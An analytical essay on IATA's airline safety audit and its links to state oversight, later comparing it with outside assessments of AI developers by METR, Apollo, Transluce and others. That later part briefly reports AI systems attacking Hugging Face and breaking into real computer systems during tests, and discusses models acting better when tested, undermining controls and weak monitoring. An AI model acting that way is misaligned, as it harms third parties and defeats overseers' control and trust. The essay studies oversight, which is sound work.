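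Accidents would probably be too rare to give a firm answer on their own. Suppose the airlines that joined late together flew three million sectors a year and had three accidents per million. They would have had 27 accidents in the three years before the audit. If the audit cut accidents by a third, there would be 18 in the three years after, and chance could easily produce that difference. The study would detect an effect only if the audit had roughly halved accidents.

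It would therefore need to measure something that happens more often than accidents. It could use serious incidents, but an airline that takes safety more seriously may report more of them. The faults that government inspectors find when they examine foreign aircraft on the ground would be better, because there are many more of them than accidents and the inspectors do not work for the airline or for IATA. However, these faults would provide little information about airlines that never fly abroad.

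Countries that made the audit compulsory by law offer another way to test its effect on accidents, because their airlines did not choose to take it. A researcher could compare how accident rates changed after the requirement in Chile or Egypt with how they changed at similar airlines in neighbouring countries. However, only nine countries required the audit in 2009, and a government that imposes it may also be tightening its own inspections, which could reduce accidents too.

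The switch to risk-based audits may offer the cleanest comparison. IATA phased them in between 2023 and 2025, so in 2024 some airlines had the new audit while others still had the old one. If the audit an airline got depended mainly on when its registration expired, the two groups should have been similar beforehand. Comparing their later accident rates would show whether an audit that finds twice as many faults also leads to safer flying, though not what the audit as a whole achieves. IATA has the dates, audit reports and accident records needed to do this.

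## Whether the audit replaces weak state oversight: evidence from cases

People who say that IOSA stands in for weak state oversight may mean that state inspectors visit an airline less because IATA's auditors have already been there. Others may mean that being on the Registry makes an airline look well supervised when its government barely supervises it, or that auditors keep the safety problems they find confidential, so inspectors never hear of them.

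These possibilities call for conflicting remedies. If inspectors don't know what auditors have found, airlines should give them the reports. But if inspectors already rely too much on the audit, more reports could give them another reason to do fewer inspections of their own.

Individual cases can show how oversight fails, but not how often. When an inspector reads an audit report and gets an airline to fix a fault, there is usually no crash, investigation or public record, so the best-documented cases are mostly failures.

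### Colgan Air

Colgan Air was an American regional airline that flew short routes for larger carriers. On 12 February 2009, one of its turboprops crashed into a house on a Continental Connection flight from Newark to Buffalo. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

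During the climb, the captain set a switch that makes the stall warning come on at a higher speed, as a precaution against ice on the wings. The first officer later requested landing speeds without mentioning ice, and received one that was 20 knots too low for icing conditions. As the aircraft slowed, the control column began to shake, which warns pilots of a coming stall. The aircraft was not yet close to stalling, but the captain caused a stall by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. He then pulled harder each time an automatic system pushed the nose down.

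The NTSB gave the captain's response as the probable cause and listed four contributing factors: the pilots did not monitor their speed, they broke the rule against unrelated conversation at low altitude, the captain managed the flight badly, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing conditions.

According to the NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the captain had failed three tests for licences or ratings before joining Colgan and disclosed only one. At Colgan he needed extra training after a check in 2005, failed another in 2006, and failed his first attempt to qualify as a captain in October 2007. Each time he practised what he had got wrong and passed, and the company did not investigate further. It had no formal programme for pilots who kept having trouble.

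Colgan's records would have made the pattern hard to see. Its computer system held only a brief description of each training session, and staff destroyed the paper forms on which instructors had graded the pilots. The company's records also date the captain's failed test to 3 October 2007, but the FAA's date it to 15 October.

IATA and the US Department of Defense had each audited Colgan in 2007 and found faults. One fault concerned the airline's internal evaluation programme, through which it was supposed to audit itself. IATA accepted Colgan's corrections in September 2007, and the Defense Department accepted them in April 2008.

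The FAA's principal operations inspector, who was responsible for overseeing Colgan's flight operations, knew about both audits but had no copy of either report. He believed IATA's findings were minor, and that an issue the Defense Department had raised was outside his responsibilities because it did not concern an FAA requirement. The NTSB did not decide whether the audit findings were minor or serious.

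The NTSB thought that a sound internal evaluation programme would probably have prevented the problems with the training records, and that the audits "might have alerted" the inspector to areas that needed a closer look. That does not make the audit findings a cause of the crash. To prevent the crash, the inspector would have had to read the audit report, then check the training records, spot the captain's pattern in records too thin to show it clearly, and persuade Colgan to retrain him. None of the 46 findings in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* mentions the IATA audit.

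### What kept the inspector from acting

Confidentiality seems to have been only part of the problem. The NTSB does not describe Colgan refusing any request for the reports. The inspector had other information about the airline's weaknesses. He told the NTSB's public hearing on the accident that the training records met the legal requirements but lacked detail, and he described Colgan's safety culture as "more reactive than I'd like". He was unaware of a 2006 FAA notice recommending extra training and supervision for pilots who repeatedly failed tests. Since he had missed his own agency's published advice, an IATA report might not have changed much.

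The inspector was also short of help. Between February 2007 and February 2008, Colgan introduced a new type of aircraft, hired a couple of hundred pilots and opened a base at Newark. The inspector had two colleagues, one for each type of aircraft. He learned to fly the new type in October and November 2007, at the same time as Colgan's own pilots, while he was responsible for supervising the trial flights the airline had to complete before carrying passengers. FAA instructions told inspectors to reconsider their plans when an airline grew quickly. The NTSB found no sign that the FAA had done so at Colgan or enlarged the team.

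Colgan is therefore weak evidence that regulators do less because of the audit. The FAA had trouble overseeing fast-growing airlines before IOSA existed. In 1996, after an accident at Tower Air, the NTSB asked for closer surveillance of such airlines. In 2005 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA inspectors could not keep up with rapid change at five growing airlines. The Colgan inspector may have been somewhat reassured by IATA's acceptance of the corrections, but there is no evidence that he skipped an inspection because of it. The NTSB's main oversight recommendation in the Colgan case was stricter surveillance of growing airlines, with enough inspectors to carry it out.

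IATA accepted the corrections in September 2007, but the NTSB says that Colgan had no sound internal evaluation programme during its period of rapid growth, which lasted until February 2008. IATA may have closed a Finding because Colgan had designed a programme, before IATA could tell whether it worked. Or only the Defense Department may have insisted on this correction, since the NTSB does not say which auditor required what. In either case, the captain's failed test, with its conflicting dates, came the month after IATA accepted the corrections.

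European inspectors found a similar problem in Ukraine in 2009, in a case that did not involve IATA. According to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 619/2009* (2009), Ukrainian Mediterranean Airlines said it had completed its plan to correct earlier faults, and the Ukrainian authority had verified this. A European team checked a sample of the corrections and found that some did not work in practice. An auditor who closes a finding on the basis of documents risks missing such failures, whether the auditor works for an industry association or a government.

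### The hearing in October 2010

Twenty months after the Colgan crash, the NTSB held a symposium on code-sharing in Washington. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, said there that the IATA and Defense Department audits had found Colgan's internal evaluation programme ineffective.

Rosenkrans reports that the NTSB's questioners also asked whether a private programme running parallel to government oversight could leave officials unaware of safety problems, because airlines released the audit reports only to current or prospective partners. Hersman asked why airlines needed the audit at all: "Why isn't the regulatory standard sufficient?"

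Mark Lennon of British Airways and Michael Quiello of United Airlines answered that the audit covered areas that regulations did not. Lennon said that governments had built their rules at a different time and with a different approach. US Airways, for example, used an IOSA audit two years after its merger with America West to check that it had combined the two operations safely. Such an audit can be useful when a company is changing faster than its inspectors can follow, as Colgan also was.

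Jim Anderson, replying for IATA, said the audit was never meant to be "pseudo-regulatory". That is a good answer to anyone who thinks IATA wants to take over the work of governments, but the problem at Colgan was almost the opposite, because the inspector had treated outside audits as largely irrelevant to his job. The more IATA stresses that its standards are voluntary, the easier it is for an inspector to conclude that an airline's failure to meet them is not his responsibility.

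On confidentiality, Anderson said that it was nearly always in an airline's interest to release its report, and Lennon said that he very rarely had a reason to refuse a request. That is probably true of well-run airlines. However, John Duncan of the FAA said that inspectors' awareness of the audits depended on each airline's relationship with its local FAA office. Inspectors are therefore least likely to see the reports of airlines that keep their distance from them, and those airlines may have more to hide.

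One solution is to require every airline to give its audit reports to its regulator. The main objection is that airlines would then be less open with auditors. The NTSB faced the same trade-off in the Colgan investigation over programmes in which airlines analyse data from ordinary flights to find risky habits. It concluded that these programmes depend on confidentiality, but still recommended making them compulsory and asked the FAA to seek legal powers to protect any data that airlines shared. A similar rule for IOSA could let inspectors read the reports without publishing them or using them to punish the airline, though it would only help inspectors who had time to read them.

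### Pakistan's pilot licences

Pakistan is a better test of whether the Registry can hide a weak authority. Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), the national carrier, says it has been registered since 2005. Dawn's *IATA audit team due next month to assess PIA safety* (2020) reports that the airline's last regular audit before the affair was in 2018.

On 22 May 2020 a PIA airliner crashed in Karachi, killing 97 people on board. A preliminary report found that the pilots had disregarded standard procedures and ignored alarms, according to The Independent (2020). A month later Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots held fake licences or had cheated in their exams. More than half of the 262 worked for PIA, which grounded 141 of its 434 pilots, according to DW's *Pakistan's PIA barred from flying to Europe for six months*.

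The pilots' association disputed these claims. In Dawn's *Credibility crisis hits PIA, CAA over ‘dubious licences’ of pilots* (2020), the association's spokesman argues that a pilot's licence is hard to forge because only Pakistan's aviation authority can issue one. This may not clear the pilots, but it helps explain why an audit could miss the problem. An auditor can check that every pilot has a current licence, but if a pilot cheated in the authority's exam, the authority still issued the licence and the airline's files will look normal. Auditors of an airline have to trust some of the state's work, so the state's mistakes may carry over into the audit's result.

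IATA blamed the authority for the affair, which its spokesman called a "serious lapse in the licensing and safety oversight by the aviation regulator". That was reasonable, but it left out the airline's part. EASA said the crash revealed "successive breaches of multiple layers of safety defences" in PIA's safety management system, which IOSA auditors examine. They may have missed weaknesses there in 2018, or the system may have got worse over the next two years.

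Foreign regulators did not trust the registration once they had reason to doubt PIA. EASA had called the airline to its headquarters to discuss safety shortcomings before the minister spoke, and it suspended PIA's authorisation from 1 July 2020. PIA also lost its British permit. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Update on Pakistan International Airlines* (2020), British law required the regulator to follow EASA's decision, so this was not an independent judgment. The United States also downgraded Pakistan's safety rating.

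PIA then tried to use the audit to win back its access to Europe. ch-aviation's *PIA decides against EU flight ban appeal, withdraws staff* reports that after EASA rejected an appeal, the airline stopped contesting the suspension and prepared for a visit by IATA's auditors. Managers believed they could convince the auditors that the airline's safety measures were sound. Hanif (2021), in *PIA passes IATA’s safety audit*, reports that PIA underwent two verification audits in 2020, one limited in scope and one covering the whole operation. It corrected the faults the auditors found, and IATA renewed its registration until June 2023.

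EASA did not change its position. By then its main concern was the Pakistani authority. In a January 2022 letter to PIA, EASA (2022) referred to a "serious degradation" of the authority's ability to certify and oversee airlines. ICAO had recently withdrawn its own warning about pilot licensing in Pakistan after an inspection. According to ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*, EASA called this an important step but kept the suspension in place. EASA lifted the suspension in November 2024. ch-aviation's *EASA allows Pakistan's PIA, AirBlue to resume Europe flights* quotes a spokesperson as saying there had been evidence that the authority's ability to oversee its airlines had "degraded below acceptable level".

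For much of that time, PIA was therefore on IATA's list of airlines that had passed the audit, but it could not fly to Europe. These decisions do not necessarily contradict each other, because IATA had judged the airline, while EASA also wanted to know whether the authority would notice if the airline got worse.

An audit every two years is a poor replacement for an authority that can inspect an airline at any time. EASA's refusal to accept the new audit also gave Pakistan more reason to reform its authority. *Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority Initiatives on Technical Support and Assistance*, a paper that Pakistan presented to ICAO's Assembly, credits the authority's reforms and a regional training programme with ending the European and British restrictions. However, if PIA had really corrected its faults by April 2021, EASA kept a reasonably safe airline out of Europe for another three and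 a half years because of the Pakistani government's failings.

The years before 2020 are less reassuring because, if the minister was right, Pakistan was licensing pilots who had cheated while PIA was both on the Registry and authorised to fly to Europe. It isn't known whether PIA's registration earned it the bonus that EASA can give registered airlines. Until the crash and the minister's public statement, the audit may have made PIA look better supervised than it was, but EASA's own authorisation would have had the same effect.

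A list of banned airlines would not include this case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2020) records that the Commission was consulting Pakistan's authority that year under its rules for the Air Safety List, but no Pakistani airline was on the list when Dawn asked the Commission about it. EASA imposed the suspension under its separate power to authorise foreign airlines. Any count of registered airlines under bans needs to include such suspensions.

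### Registered airlines in downgraded countries

Registration also did not exempt an airline from the suspension of American code-shares that followed an FAA downgrade of its country. In December 2010 the FAA had 22 of the 102 countries it had assessed in Category 2, including Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel and Croatia. El Al of Israel and Croatia Airlines both belonged to IATA and were presumably registered, since IATA had every remaining member on the Registry by April 2009.

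The FAA's John Barbagallo told the 2010 symposium that this programme had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other, because it "has teeth". He also said it had brought more than 100 countries into compliance. That seems inconsistent with the FAA's own figures, since only 80 of the 102 countries met the standard at the time, and some of them must have met it from the start. Still, a government has good reason to act when its airlines' income is at stake.

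Kazakhstan shows why European and American regulators do not let a good airline make up for a bad authority. ICAO examined the country in April 2009 and found that its aviation authority had issued most of its air operator certificates without involving a qualified airworthiness inspector, and had declared most aircraft airworthy without a technical inspection. The authority told the European Commission that it had suspended or revoked 11 of its 69 certificates on 1 April, but some of those were listed as valid two months later. Kazakh law also allowed several airlines to operate the same aircraft at once, which made it unclear who was responsible for maintenance.

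The Commission based its case against the authority on ICAO's audit, inspections of Kazakh aircraft at European airports, and hearings with officials and airlines. An IOSA audit of a Kazakh airline could have tested its maintenance department, but could not have shown whether the authority would ground the airline's aircraft if maintenance later became unsafe.

In all these cases, the regulators that discounted or ignored the certificate were large and well staffed, with their own inspectors, access to ICAO's findings and the power to close a valuable market. A small authority deciding whether to admit a foreign airline, or a traveller choosing a domestic flight, may have little information besides the Registry. If anyone mistakes a certificate for evidence of good state oversight, it is probably them. No well-documented case shows this happening, but nobody is likely to investigate such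 a case.

### Mills on complements and crowding out

The most direct academic study of the question is *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, by Russell Mills of Bowling Green State University. Mills asks whether private programmes fill gaps in public regulation or add to it, and whether they help or hinder governments that want their own programmes.

Scholars disagree about whether private oversight replaces state oversight or supports it. Some think private and public authority compete, so growth in one "crowds out" the other. On this view, a government that sees an industry regulating itself never builds the capacity to regulate it. Others think each can support the other, with the government giving the private scheme legitimacy and the scheme giving the government information and expertise it lacks.

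Mills examines two IATA programmes, IOSA and STEADES, a database of safety incidents to which 177 airlines sent more than 160,000 anonymised reports in 2013. The method is process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a sequence of events from documents and interviews to see whether it fits a proposed explanation. Mills tests these propositions:

- Private programmes complement public ones when industry and regulators have the same goals.
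- They also complement public enforcement when regulators are short of resources, because they provide data.
- Governments recognise a private programme once many companies have joined it.
- A successful private programme complements public regulation where a public programme already exists. Where none exists, politicians may press regulators to build a rival, which can crowd out the private one.

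Mills finds support for all of these except the one about recognition, where the evidence is mixed. Airlines and regulators both want to avoid crashes, because a crash damages the reputation of the whole industry. Mills therefore sees IOSA as a complement to state oversight, and regulators use it to stretch limited resources.

The finding about crowding out concerns STEADES. In 2014 the EU adopted a regulation creating a public system for collecting incident reports, partly because regulators did not have full access to the data that airlines held. IATA objected that people would report less if they thought a regulator might punish them. Mills warns that the new system could crowd out a private one that works well, but this was a prediction, since Mills still describes STEADES as a robust source of information. Even if the prediction came true, the public might gain if regulators could see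 data that airlines had kept among themselves. The public would lose only if employees stopped reporting, and the study has no figures on that.

The study's conclusion about IOSA is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Mills relies on official documents, published interviews, other scholars' accounts and IATA's own reports and presentations. These are good sources for when a programme began and who endorsed it, but they are unlikely to reveal that a government stopped hiring inspectors because its airlines were on the Registry. The study does not compare inspections before and after regulators began using the audit. Mills also treats regulators' use of IOSA data as a sign that the audit is very rigorous, although a regulator might use the data because it is convenient.

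The choice of cases is also a problem. Testing whether shared goals make private programmes complementary requires some programmes in which the goals differ, but both of Mills's cases come from the same association in the same industry. The goals may also be less alike than the study assumes. Airlines and regulators both want to avoid crashes, but they may disagree about how much an airline should spend to make one slightly less likely.

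The study's use of "complement" is also unclear. Mills writes that IOSA became complementary largely because it was a "replacement" for redundant public audits. But an audit that replaces a public one is a substitute, even if the public one was unnecessary. Elsewhere in the study, the redundant audits are mainly those that airlines carried out on one another. If IOSA replaced only those, it did not replace any state oversight, and the conclusion that it is a complement is better supported.

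Mills also states that ICAO made an IOSA audit a requirement for both airlines and regulators, but this appears to be a mistake. By Mills's own account, ICAO issued a manual telling airlines and regulators to set up programmes for self-auditing and voluntary reporting. An airline could follow that guidance with its own staff, without contacting IATA. ICAO has endorsed IOSA, but IATA claims only that ICAO's safety plan recognises the audit, although it would have every reason to mention a requirement. This matters because Mills uses the supposed requirement to argue that official backing caused the growth in participation.

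Other programmes provide better evidence that regulators sometimes do less when companies check themselves. According to Mills, a 2011 study by Short and Toffel found that regulators rewarded companies in self-audit and disclosure programmes with fewer inspections. This makes it a realistic possibility that states also do less oversight because of IOSA.

Close cooperation can also make regulators less alert. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, studied FAA programmes through which airlines and their staff report their own violations. They found that trust was essential to these programmes but could also lead regulators to ignore warning signs, as in an incident involving Southwest Airlines. IOSA was not part of that case, but an inspector who trusts an airline because it passed an audit could make the same mistake.

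### Whether private regulation needs a state behind it

Some scholars argue that private regulation works only if a government stands ready to step in. Joseph Rees, whom Mills cites, called the government the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Companies may usually follow their own industry's rules, but partly because they know the government could impose something worse if they don't.

Mills, Koliba and Reiss (2018) make a similar argument about the FAA's disclosure programmes in *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet*, based on more than a dozen interviews with inspectors and airline safety officials, observation of meetings and public records. If a regulator relies on voluntary disclosure without the threat of fines or the loss of a certificate, they argue, companies will often put their shareholders first. They also think it helps to involve a third party with different interests. In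 one FAA programme, employee unions make it harder for airlines to deceive the regulator on a large scale and for the regulator to use the reports to punish people. IOSA has no equivalent, since airlines control IATA and the audited airline controls who reads the report.

The history of IOSA supports part of this argument. American rules created much of the demand for the audit, although pressure from alliances and IATA also mattered. But if the audit explains even part of the wide gap in accident rates in regions with weak authorities, it improves safety somewhat even without a strong government in the airline's home country.

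In Pakistan's case, the strong government was abroad. EASA could withhold PIA's access to Europe until the Pakistani authority improved. IATA's auditors could get the airline to correct particular faults, but they had no comparable power over the authority. However, EASA's power stopped at the EU's borders, so PIA could still carry passengers within Pakistan, where only the authority that EASA did not trust could ground the airline.

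## How outsiders assess AI developers today

AI has no equivalent of IOSA. As of December 2026, a handful of agreements allow outside organisations to examine some of a developer's models and records, on terms the two negotiate. Assessors have gained much more access over the past year, and some have published criticism of the developers they assessed. But developers choose their assessors and can keep some of the evidence from the public, and the published terms don't require developers to fix the problems assessors find.

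### From testing models to working inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4. In a typical recent case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It took no payment, but Anthropic could edit METR's summary before the two agreed on a final text.

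Apollo Research, another assessor, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this kind of test comes too late. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public can, and the model could do serious harm in that time. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model can't show. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

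For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. This pilot is probably the closest anyone has come so far to the airline audit, because one assessor put several competitors through the same process. However, it was voluntary and lasted a month.

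In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to what Amodei described, while OpenAI's are narrower.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

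Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Its six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information from its reports but cannot veto them, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights.

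A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
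- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

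| | Airline audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | IATA | No common standard; METR judges Anthropic's own claims | No common standard; the two agree on a scope |
| Who chooses the assessor | IATA | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | The airline | Donors fund METR; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
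| What the assessor may see | Manuals, records, staff and operations | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who controls publication | The airline owns the report; IATA publishes the Registry | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| What follows from failure | The airline cannot register and may lose IATA membership | No published penalty | No published penalty; a board committee gets the full report |

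The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction at OpenAI. Much of the reason for putting assessors inside a company is the danger from models the public has never seen. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, such as from computer logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

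Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is worth having but falls short of Altman's promise.

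### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards.

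The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", presumably the skills to do harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed a severe form that affects a model's behaviour in every setting. Even if all this is wrong, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophic outcomes.

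Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new access terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

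The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards had convinced them. They thought the report fell far short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

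This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. If a model is safe because it can't do much, the next model may not be safe. The reviewers' doubts about the monitoring also show the value of inside access, since the public report would have given even a careful reader too favourable an impression.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too crude, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because the model had been in use for some time, METR's own tests had found it incapable of such research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. It would probably have disagreed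 on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic was expected to revise the report after the review.

That reasoning is sound for a model that has already been released, but it wouldn't help before a release. Airline auditors face this problem less, because an airline that passes the audit usually flies much the same aircraft the following month.

In November METR published two more assessments, both with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That question is hard to settle months later, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

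The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe which evidence they affected.

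The "lightweight" October review reached the public without redactions, while redactions removed most of the key evidence from the deeper November assessment. An assessor with more access will see more truly sensitive material, so the redactions aren't necessarily a sign of bad faith. But better access does not automatically give outsiders more to check. They have to trust METR's judgement instead, much as an airline's passengers have to trust that IATA's auditors closed the right Findings.

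Preparing for outside assessment has also helped a developer find a problem it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and had found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Airlines similarly seem to correct many faults while they prepare for IOSA.

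### How independent the assessors are

METR relies on donations, though AI companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its dependence on these companies is more social than financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

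The last objection is the most convincing. Amodei's comparison with banking makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot send its government supervisors away. The social ties are also a problem, but METR has repeatedly said in its published reviews that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR would be as blunt if it thought a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

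Other assessors have closer commercial ties. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments and will use them to improve the company's models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. IATA bars auditors from auditing an airline they have advised in the past two years. A similar rule would exclude Goodfire, and perhaps Apollo, which has worked with OpenAI on testing its training methods.

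### Nothing agreed to audit against

IOSA auditors check airlines against about 900 written standards, but AI assessors have no such list. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded assessments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, and wants developers to publish more of the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out what good standards would be.

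Existing standards mostly concern the assessor's working conditions. Transluce will describe its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Using the standard should make assessments easier to compare, though a developer could meet it and still have a dangerous model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, looks like the natural counterpart to IATA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founding announcement requires members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. These conditions are too general for an auditor to test, and the founders did not provide for audits of members. The Forum has mainly published technical guidance and helped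 its members share information about threats and weaknesses. It has the membership that an industry audit would need, but its founding conditions include nothing like the rule under which 21 airlines lost their place in IATA.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for filling this gap. It proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how managers make safety decisions.

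Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best practice of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. The proposal treats this as the baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
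- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's access at Anthropic seems to go some way towards AAL-2, although its published reviews cover only parts of the company's risks. Even if developers had no obligation to reach them, the levels would be useful for showing how thorough an assessment was. The airlines' Registry doesn't show this for its audits, and press coverage of AI assessments often leaves it out too.

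Several proposals borrow from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. As evidence that companies can share secrets safely, they note that companies already show their financial records to accountants and potential buyers.

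Aviation has had to solve some of the same problems. IATA eventually stopped airlines from choosing their auditors by taking over the work itself, but it has no outside supervisor with the powers that Brundage and colleagues propose. An airline also stays registered for two years and has to report major events in between. Under their proposal, by contrast, an AI audit would state the assumptions behind its conclusions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true, because a change to a model could make the conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

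The many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would probably be among the first to benefit from a growing market for audits, so the recommendations on access and funding call for some caution. There is less reason to doubt the diagnosis, because OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted it by admitting that there are no standards and that paying one's own assessor is a poor arrangement.

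### What governments require

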